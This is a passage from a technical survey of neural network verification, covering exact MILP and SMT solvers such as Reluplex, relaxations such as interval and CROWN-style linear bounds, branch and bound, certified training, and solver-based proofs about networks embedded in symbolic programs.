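Splitting the input space works best when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, and halving each range gives 32 boxes. Each additional input doubles that number, which makes the approach impractical for the driving images.

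## Exact solvers and relaxations for neural networks, 2017 to 2021

Dividing up the input space is impractical for an image made of 230,400 numbers. Verifiers for large inputs use the structure of the network instead, and researchers developed two ways to do this between 2017 and 2021. Exact solvers consider the possible states of each neuron and always reach an answer eventually, but they may take a very long time. Relaxations replace each neuron with a simpler object whose possible outputs include all the true ones. This gives safe bounds quickly, but they may be too loose to prove robustness. By 2021 the fastest verifiers combined relaxations with case splitting.

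### Robustness as a positive margin

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest one. Write t for the correct class and s for the scores. The classifier is robust at x if, for every other class i,

min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ s_t(x′) − s_i(x′) ] > 0

The difference in brackets is the margin. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, point out that adding a final layer that computes the margin reduces every robustness question to whether the minimum of a single output is positive. A softmax at the end doesn't change the answer, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The action selector in the driving example gives braking a probability above 0.5 exactly when the margin of braking over accelerating is positive.

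Bounding the margin between two classes' scores directly works better than bounding each score separately. Suppose a network computes a number h between 0 and 5, then outputs h + 1 for the correct class and h for the wrong one. The margin is always 1, but the scores' ranges, 1 to 6 and 0 to 5, overlap, so comparing them can't prove that the correct class always scores higher. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoid this problem by merging the subtraction into the network's last linear layer.

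### One binary variable for each undecided neuron

A ReLU network is linear except at its ReLUs. Suppose a verifier already knows that the input z of one ReLU lies between l and u for every image in the ε-ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such neurons stable and all others unstable. For each unstable neuron they introduce a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities for the neuron's output y:

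y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If a is 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0. The entire verification question is then a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers have used general-purpose MILP solvers for decades.

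A network with two neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the absolute value of x, so the true range of y is 0 to 1. Both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. If only the first neuron is active, x is at least 0 and y = x. If only the second is active, x is at most 0 and y = −x. If both are active, or neither, x and y must be 0. Over all four cases, the smallest value of y is 0 and the largest is 1, so the MILP gives the exact range.

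A solver rarely needs to go through every case. It first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. For the first neuron, the constraints are then y₁ ≤ a and y₁ ≤ x + 1 − a, so y₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, whatever the value of a. The second neuron's output is likewise at most (1 − x)/2, and the two limits add up to 1. The relaxed problem therefore proves that y ≤ 1 without deciding the state of either neuron.

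This depends on tight values for l and u. With l = −1000 and u = 1000, the same relaxation would let the first neuron output 500 at x = 0, compared with 0.5 for the tight values and a true output of 0. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute fast interval bounds first and use slower linear programming only on neurons that those bounds leave undecided. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and the solver explored no branches for the median image. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. They could also verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because a large share of the ReLUs were stable.

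Even the best l and u leave a gap when a neuron has several inputs. The encoding uses the big-M method, a standard way to express logical choices in optimisation problems. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the relaxation is ideal for a neuron with one input but can be quite poor for one with more, because the constraints involve the inputs only through their weighted sum. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the true output at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5.

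### Reluplex and case splitting

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver specifically for ReLU networks. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which means it handles formulas that mix logic with arithmetic. The user describes a violation of the property, and the solver looks for an input that produces it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

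Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It first satisfies the linear equations with the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, while ignoring the ReLUs. It then repairs any pair of variables that violates its ReLU. Katz and colleagues trace the algorithm on the equations from the example above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5.

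1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the algorithm sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, the algorithm raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which does not match. The algorithm raises the input to 0.5.
4. The input equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5. Its output of 0 is already correct.

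Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is an answer. Proving that no answer exists takes more work. Suppose we ask whether any x between −1 and 1 makes y at least 1.5. No series of repairs can satisfy every constraint, so Reluplex eventually splits the problem into two cases. When x ≥ 0, the network reduces to y = x, and when x ≤ 0, it reduces to y = −x. Simplex finds a contradiction in both cases, so no such x exists.

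Every split replaces one problem with two, so n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ problems. To avoid this, Reluplex splits on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons and may make them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex answered all eight simple questions in a test with a four-hour limit per question, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and no general SMT solver answered more than two. Gurobi's failures are weak evidence against MILP, because Katz and colleagues gave it an encoding that used a single very large constant in place of the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues later found their own MILP verifier to be 100 to 1,000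 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change.

Harder properties can require many splits and long running times. Reluplex proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, which took about 4.6 days in total and more than 1.5 million splits. It timed out on the other four networks. At one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds for a perturbation size of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1, since a larger region usually leaves more neurons undecided. Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex in 2019, also relies on case splitting and supports other piecewise linear functions.

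### Network verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved a limit on all exact methods. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies further linear constraints. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

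The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by AND, and each clause joins three concepts or negated concepts by OR. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the network can compute "not x" as 1 − x and a clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the outputs for all m clauses, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the sum equal m.

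Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the original proof did not rule these out correctly. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons for each input that computes ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a tiny δ, and they required the result to be at most δ. As Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show, every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, including 0.5. They replace the expression with

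ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. This is the worked example shifted by one half. It also shows why undecided neurons can double the work. Each such pair of ReLUs encodes one free choice between true and false, and n pairs encode the 2ⁿ possible worlds of a formula with n concepts.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a solution is easy to check. The original proof uses an input as the solution, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of every ReLU, because fixing these states leaves only a linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, whatever the size of the input. Restricting the architecture in other ways helps little, since the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and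 a single output.

These hard networks are artificial, but Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the difficulty does not depend on exact coincidences among their weights. He considers networks whose weights and biases all receive independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹. A sound and complete verifier that ran in polynomial expected time on every such network would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers also consider impossible.

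Soltanalian's construction uses four ReLUs per clause, and the network's highest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. He starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be true or at least a tenth must be false, so the difference in output between the two kinds grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the noise changes the answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). The theorem concerns the worst base network and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

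### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives up exactness for speed. It passes a lower and an upper bound through each operation in turn. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and radius r. For an affine layer, which computes Wz + b from its input z, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. An increasing function such as ReLU or sigmoid is even simpler, because applying it to the two bounds gives the new bounds. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

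In the worked example, the input x has centre 0 and radius 1, and so does −x. The ReLUs turn each interval into 0 to 1, which has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Adding the two gives centre 1 and radius 1, so IBP returns the range 0 to 2, twice as wide as the true range. The result is too wide because IBP adds two maxima that cannot occur together. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but their intervals do not record which input produced each value.

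Such errors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a layer turns two numbers p and q into p + q and p − q. Applying it twice gives 2p and 2q. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, the true output ranges are then −2 to 2, but IBP returns −4 to 4 because it treats p + q and p − q as unrelated. After twenty such layers, its intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Networks trained in the ordinary way mix positive and negative weights throughout, and much of what they compute depends on cancellations that IBP cannot account for.

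### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids part of this loss by bounding outputs with linear functions of the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced an influential version called CROWN. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, it uses two lines:

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

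The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, as in the relaxed MILP. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no approximation. To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. It computes l and u for every neuron, one layer after another.
2. Starting from the margin, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line. If the neuron's coefficient is positive, it uses the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line, because a larger output would then reduce the margin.
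3. It collects the terms, which gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeats the replacement until only the network's input is left.
4. The bound now has the form Σ wⱼ x′ⱼ + d. Its minimum over the ε-ball in the ℓ∞ norm is Σ wⱼ xⱼ + d − ε · Σ |wⱼ|.

In the worked example, the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, sum to 1 because the x terms cancel. The lower lines, αx and −αx, sum to 0. Linear bounds therefore give the exact range, 0 to 1. They succeed where IBP fails because CROWN adds each pair of lines as functions of the same x.

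The slope of the lower line can decide whether a proof succeeds. Consider a slightly harder network with the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.3,

again for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0, so the network is robust. CROWN replaces the second ReLU with its upper line, 0.75 · (x + 1), and obtains m(x) ≥ αx − 0.375x − 0.075. With α = 1 the lowest value of this line is −0.7, with α = 0 it is −0.45, and with the best slope, 0.375, it is −0.075. CROWN chooses slopes by a simple rule for each neuron. An earlier method had required the upper and lower lines to be parallel, and the freer choice increased the perturbation size that Zhang and colleagues could certify by up to 26%. A successor, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. In this example even the best slope leaves the question open.

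CROWN handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also covers curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, by bounding the curve with lines above and below it. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended the method from simple stacks of layers to any computational graph. Its library, auto_LiRPA, applies a bounding rule to each operation in the graph, much as training libraries apply a derivative rule to each operation. This generality later made it possible to bound a network and an arithmetic circuit together, which also requires bounds for multiplication.

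Much of the remaining looseness comes from the values of l and u, since a wider interval puts the upper line further from the ReLU. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli estimate these values by running the network on random inputs from the ε-ball. They could certify perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. However, the estimates may miss an extreme value, so a verifier that uses them is not strictly sound, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

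### Branch and bound makes linear bounds complete

When a bound is too loose to settle a question, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the question into cases and bounds each one separately. If the lower bound in a case is positive, the case needs no further work. If not, the verifier looks for a counterexample or splits the case again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound in which the cases are the two states of a ReLU.

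Splitting helps even IBP, and in the worked example two cases are enough to remove the error. If x lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and IBP returns the range 0 to 1. It returns the same range for x between −1 and 0.

The harder network also needs only one split, on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 0.5x + 0.05, which is at least 0.05. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and the second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Its upper line is now 0.5 · (x + 1), so m(x) ≥ 0.05 − 0.25x, which is also at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

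In a deep network, a condition such as "this neuron is active" constrains an intermediate value, and CROWN has no direct way to use it. Its last step minimises over the whole ε-ball, including inputs outside the case. For the case x ≥ 0 in the example, minimising 0.5x + 0.05 from −1 to 1 gives −0.45, which loses the benefit of splitting. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds the condition to the bound itself. If a case requires z ≥ 0, it subtracts β · z from the bound for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the bound for inputs inside the case, so the bound remains valid there. In the example z is x, and with β = 0.5 the expression becomes 0.05 for every x, so minimising over the whole ball gives the correct minimum for x ≥ 0.

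The program finds good values of β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, and it can process many cases at once on a graphics processor. On benchmarks for complete verification, Wang and colleagues found it up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear in that case, and the best β gives the exact minimum. If the user stops the program early, the lowest bound among the open cases is still a sound lower bound on the margin.

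The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the verification competition in 2021 and 2026. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it also uses a MILP solver for smaller networks, with l and u from α-CROWN. It further tightens the bounds with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations.

### Training networks to be verifiable

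A verifier can only prove robustness that a network has, and networks trained by standard methods have little. Adversarial training, a common remedy, attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. But an attack may miss the worst case. Gowal and colleagues show a digit 8 that a seemingly robust network still classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the image as a 2.

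Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead. In the version by Gowal and colleagues, IBP supplies the bound. The program builds a pessimistic list of scores, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The training loss is

L = κ · loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(pessimistic scores).

Applying the full pessimistic loss from the beginning makes training unstable. The program therefore starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target.

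Training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight. The formula r′ = |W| r suggests how. The radius grows with the absolute size of the weights, so the loss penalises large weights that cancel each other. If no weights were negative, IBP would be exact, because the darkest allowed image would minimise every neuron at once and the brightest would maximise every neuron. But such a network could only compute functions that never decrease when a pixel gets brighter, which is of little use for recognising objects. Tight intervals thus restrict what the network can learn, and Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and verified accuracy. A network that ignored its input would be perfectly robust, but it would misclassify nearly all images.

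Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The table gives the results from 2018, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand classes.

| Images | Perturbation size ε | Best earlier certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with IBP training |
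|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | none | 6.13% |

The loosest of the bounding methods thus produced the best certified networks of its time, because it needed little enough computation for large networks and long training runs. The guarantee weakens quickly on harder images. Two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images had no certificate, and 6.13% on ImageNet is useful only by comparison with the 0.1% from guessing. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues checked each image with a MILP solver. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as not robust. The true robustness may therefore be somewhat higher. They chose an exact solver because training with one kind of bound tends to make a network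 easy to verify with that kind only.

Later work tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. Xu, Shi and Zhang trained larger architectures with linear bounds, and reduced the extra computation these bounds need when there are many classes. SABR, a method from 2022, applies IBP to a small box inside the ε-ball, centred near a point that an attack has found. In the worked example, a box from 0.6 to 1 leaves the second neuron inactive, and IBP returns the exact range, 0.6 to 1. Other methods train on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss, with the weight controlling how strongly the interval bounds restrict the network. With either SABR or a weighted average, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the certificate must come from a separate verifier after training, usually one based on branch and bound.

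## Solver-based proofs about networks inside symbolic programs, 2020 to 2026

A MILP or SMT solver can handle a ReLU network because each neuron amounts to a few linear constraints and a choice between two cases. Much ordinary program code has the same form, since an "if" statement is also a choice between cases. From 2020 on, several groups therefore gave a solver both the networks and the program around them. Unlike the reasoning layers described so far, these programs use a network's decisions and ignore its probabilities, and many run in a loop, so each decision affects the network's next input.

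### Two aircraft avoiding a collision

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues verified systems of several agents that share an environment. Each agent observes the environment through a ReLU network, and a symbolic part lists the actions the agent may take. At every step all agents act at once, the environment changes, and the networks process the new state.

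The specification language is a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve. A formula can express that a group can make a condition true after k steps, whatever the other agents do, or that the group cannot prevent the condition from being true after k steps. The number of steps must be fixed, because without a bound no algorithm can settle every case.

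Suppose the question is whether one aircraft can always reach a safe distance from another in k steps. The tool of Akintunde and colleagues, VENMAS, searches for a starting state in which it cannot:

1. For each action of the first aircraft, the tool creates a separate copy of the next state. All copies must satisfy their constraints, because the counterexample has to defeat every action.
2. In each copy, it adds a binary variable for each possible response of the second aircraft. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and it switches on the constraints for that response.
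3. It adds the linear constraints for the networks and repeats the procedure from each copy until step k.
4. It passes the resulting MILP to the solver Gurobi. If the MILP has no solution, the property holds.

With two actions per aircraft, the number of copies doubles at each step and reaches 32 after five steps. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that some of those problems are harder than verifying a network alone, which is NP-complete.

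In the test case, each pilot follows advice from VerticalCAS, a prototype collision-avoidance system. It has nine networks, one for each previous piece of advice, and each network has four inputs and seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. A step lasts one second. The starting states differed only in the relative height of the aircraft, which could be anywhere within two feet of a chosen value. When that value was 50 or 90 feet, Gurobi finished five-step checks in 9 to 10 seconds. When it was −30 or 10 feet, three-step checks took between 5 and 17 minutes, and four-step checks exceeded the one-hour limit.

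Splitting the problem into many smaller MILPs helped in some cases and hurt in others. It cut the solving time for one three-step question from 303 seconds to 59, but timed out on another that the single MILP solved in 0.67 seconds. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) later studied systems with arbitrarily many agents.

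### Specifications that contain a network

A safe distance between aircraft is easy to define in feet, but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore allow a specification to refer to other networks. Their language, NESAL, has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the outputs. For a vehicle that must slow down at stop signs, the specification is

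{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

Here f is the network that controls the vehicle, and g is a "specification network" trained only to detect stop signs. The first condition ensures that both receive the same image.

The translation combines the usual neuron constraints for both networks with the negation of the final condition. Any solution is therefore an image on which g detects a sign but f does not slow down. Xie and colleagues modified Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, to accept several networks at once. If Marabou finds no solution, the property holds for every possible image.

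The proof has limited meaning when g is wrong. If g misses a stop sign, the property places no requirement on f for that image, so a network g that never detected a stop sign would make the property true for every f. If g detects a sign that is not there, the property still requires the vehicle to slow down, and the verifier may reject a good controller.

A proof is still informative if g is accurate. If an image contains a stop sign and f does not slow down, g must have missed the sign too, so f's miss rate cannot exceed g's on the same images. An engineer can estimate g's miss rate by testing. But a perturbation could still hide the sign from both networks. To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture.

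Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks that classified handwritten digits or traffic signs, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. In the largest pair, each network had three hidden layers of 35 neurons and took traffic-sign images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Only one task timed out. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied a simple version of the stop-sign property, "if the detector for class c returns yes, the classifier outputs c", which Xie and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of the images. All the remaining tasks produced counterexamples, which is unsurprising because training had not encouraged any of the properties.

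A specification network can also exclude unrealistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and its error is usually large on inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues required a property to hold only where this error was small. With this condition, the counterexamples for digit classifiers resembled digits instead of random noise.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

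Even when a property is precisely defined, engineers express it in units such as metres, while networks usually receive rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs stated in the engineers' units with proofs stated in the network's rescaled numbers. Their specification language, Vehicle, is meant to close this gap.

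They model a neuro-symbolic program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The function e converts meaningful quantities into network inputs, f is the network, u converts its outputs back, and s is the surrounding program. A proof about the whole program then has three parts:

- The network f has a property Ξ, stated over its raw inputs and outputs.
- For any network g with property Ξ, the converted function u ∘ g ∘ e has a property Φ, stated over meaningful quantities.
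- For any function h with property Φ, the program s(h) has the desired property Ψ.

A network verifier can prove the first part. The third suits a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write. Neither tool suits the second part, because network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion functions, and a person using a proof assistant might have to write out a property over tens of thousands of inputs.

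Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network adjusts its sideways velocity from the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor error is at most 0.25. A proof by induction over time in the proof assistant Agda shows that the following property Φ of the controller is enough. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

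−1.25 < output + 2 · current − previous < 1.25

The conversion function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto network inputs from 0 to 1, so a position is 8x − 4 for an input x. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the inputs for the current and previous readings and y is the output, the middle expression becomes y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The property fails if this is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Vehicle's compiler therefore gives Marabou two queries, one for each of these conditions:

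16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75  and  16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25

If neither query has a solution, the controller has property Φ. The user writes only the version in metres.

The compiler also translates the same specification into a loss function for training, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the property. For the larger proof about the car, it produces an Agda statement that the network has property Φ. Agda relies on Vehicle's stored result rather than rechecking the network, together with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file that reveals whether the file has changed since verification.

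Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations to loss functions and Marabou queries are sound, but they did not formalise its export to Agda. Vehicle is limited to linear constraints because Marabou is, and it treats network arithmetic as exact. Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy example and give no running time. Its controller has three layers and two inputs.

### Proofs that travel with the program

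Komendantskaya (2025) generalises this approach in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*. In proof-carrying code, an older idea from programming-language research, programmers write a program and the proof of its correctness in one framework so that the proof always matches the program. Her example is a car following another. Differential equations describe the distance between them, and a network controls the braking. The cars never collide if the network brakes with at least strength B whenever the distance exceeds v²/2B, where v is the relative speed. This condition contains a square, so Vehicle could not pass it to Marabou unchanged.

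The approach also requires trust in the solver, which may contain bugs or make rounding errors. A mature verifier is too complex to prove correct as a whole. Komendantskaya describes how Marabou can instead output a certificate that a much simpler program checks. The certificate records the tree of case splits and, for each final case, a way to combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a combination exists whenever the constraints have no solution. For example, suppose the question is whether the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, can reach 1.5. In the case x ≥ 0, the constraints are y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. Adding them gives 1.5 ≤ 1, so the case is impossible, and the checker only needs to confirm the addition.

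The first checker, written in C++, had no proof of correctness. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct there. Komendantskaya calls for similar certificates for solvers that give probabilistic guarantees, but such certificates would require proof assistants with extensive libraries for probability theory.

### One formula for training and verification

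A formula can be translated directly into a loss function by scoring each condition by how badly it is violated and taking the maximum score when conditions are joined by "and". The gradient of the maximum depends only on the worst violation, so the other conditions don't contribute to the training update.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, replace the maximum with a smooth function. In their logic, lower numbers are more true, and a formula holds when its exact value is at most 0. For two conditions with values a and b, the smooth "and" is

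(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

As p grows, this function approaches the maximum. With p = 1, a satisfied condition at −1 and a violated one at 2 give about 2.05. The violated condition gets about 95% of the gradient and the satisfied one 5%, so training still protects the satisfied condition. A known theorem rules out a function that gives every condition some of the gradient, is associative, and gives "a and a" the same value as a. Flinkow and colleagues drop the last requirement, so "a and a" becomes a + (log 2)/p.

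They trained networks with several such logics, then used Vehicle and Marabou to verify the same formulas. One test required MNIST classifications to stay correct for perturbations up to ε = 0.2, with 30 seconds per verification.

| Training method | Accuracy | Share of images on which an attack failed | Share proved robust | Share undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
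| Gödel logic (exact maximum) | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DL2, an earlier logic designed for training | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with Gödel logic (second row) seemed robust because attacks failed on nearly 95% of the images, but Marabou found violations on almost all the images it checked. A likely reason is that the gradients of this logic vanish once a condition holds, leaving the attack no direction to follow. The results for quantitative linear logic varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

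In another test, closer to a neuro-symbolic system, a network had to recognise which faces of a die were visible, and a rule required it to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou proved that the network obeyed this rule under perturbations of up to 4/255 for 14.7% of the images after training with the new logic, and for 6.2% after ordinary training. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

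### Behaviour trees and time

A behaviour tree is a controller common in robotics. At each signal, or tick, control passes down from the root. Some nodes run their children in order until one succeeds, others until one fails, and the leaves check conditions or perform actions. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, allow leaves to call neural networks. Their tool, BehaVerify, translates the tree, the networks and the environment into a model for nuXmv, an existing program that checks properties of systems over time. Users write specifications as invariants, which must hold at every tick, or in the temporal logics LTL and CTL, which can also express that something must eventually happen.

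Serbinowska and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a network. One reproduces its arithmetic with fixed-point numbers, and the other stores its precomputed output for every possible input in a table. For a drone on a small grid with a 300-neuron network, nuXmv verified an invariant in 153 seconds with the first encoding and 0.07 seconds with the second. On a larger grid, with 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions, nuXmv proved in 29 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle, but did not finish checking within an hour whether it always reaches its target.

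When a network is encoded as a table, the computation needed depends on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the network's size. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) used two networks with 1,000 neurons on a 10 by 10 grid, which required only 10,000 table rows. The networks were 100% and 99.95% accurate on their training data. For both, nuXmv proved in less than a second that the drone avoids obstacles. With the 100% accurate network, it also proved in 9 seconds that the drone always reaches its target. With the other, it took 33 seconds to find a counterexample in which the drone stops and never moves again. This failure cannot be expressed directly as a property of the network alone, because it arises only when the same decision repeats over time.

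The table method does not work for images, which have too many possible values to list. It also needs inputs with finitely many values, so a proof for whole-number inputs does not cover the fractions between them.

### How solvers compare with circuits

The table compares the largest cases that each approach has solved.

| Work | Specification language | Solver | Largest case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
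| Akintunde and colleagues | Bounded alternating-time logic | Gurobi | Two aircraft over five steps | 9 to 10 seconds |
| Xie and colleagues | NESAL | Marabou | Two networks with 105 hidden neurons each | Under 30 minutes |
| Daggitt and colleagues | Vehicle | Marabou, with Agda | Controller with two inputs | None given |
| Serbinowska and colleagues (2025) | Invariants, LTL and CTL | nuXmv | 6.25 million inputs | 29 seconds, for an invariant |
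| Flinkow and colleagues | Quantitative linear logic | Marabou, through Vehicle | Digit images with ε = 0.2 | Up to 30 seconds per image |

Compiled circuits compute one answer from one set of concept probabilities. They have no built-in way to represent time, an opponent, or an environment that responds to the answer. Solver-based methods can represent all three, and Vehicle can make the result a lemma in a proof about a physical system.

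However, none of these methods computes the probability of an answer the way a circuit does, so they would miss the failure in the driving example where the detector's decisions stay the same but the probability that the rules hold falls below 0.5. To prove anything about that probability, a solver has to handle products of network outputs, which are not piecewise linear. Akintunde and colleagues note that piecewise linear functions can approximate other functions to any precision. But each approximation adds cases to the problem, and a proof about the approximation covers the real system only if it also bounds the error.

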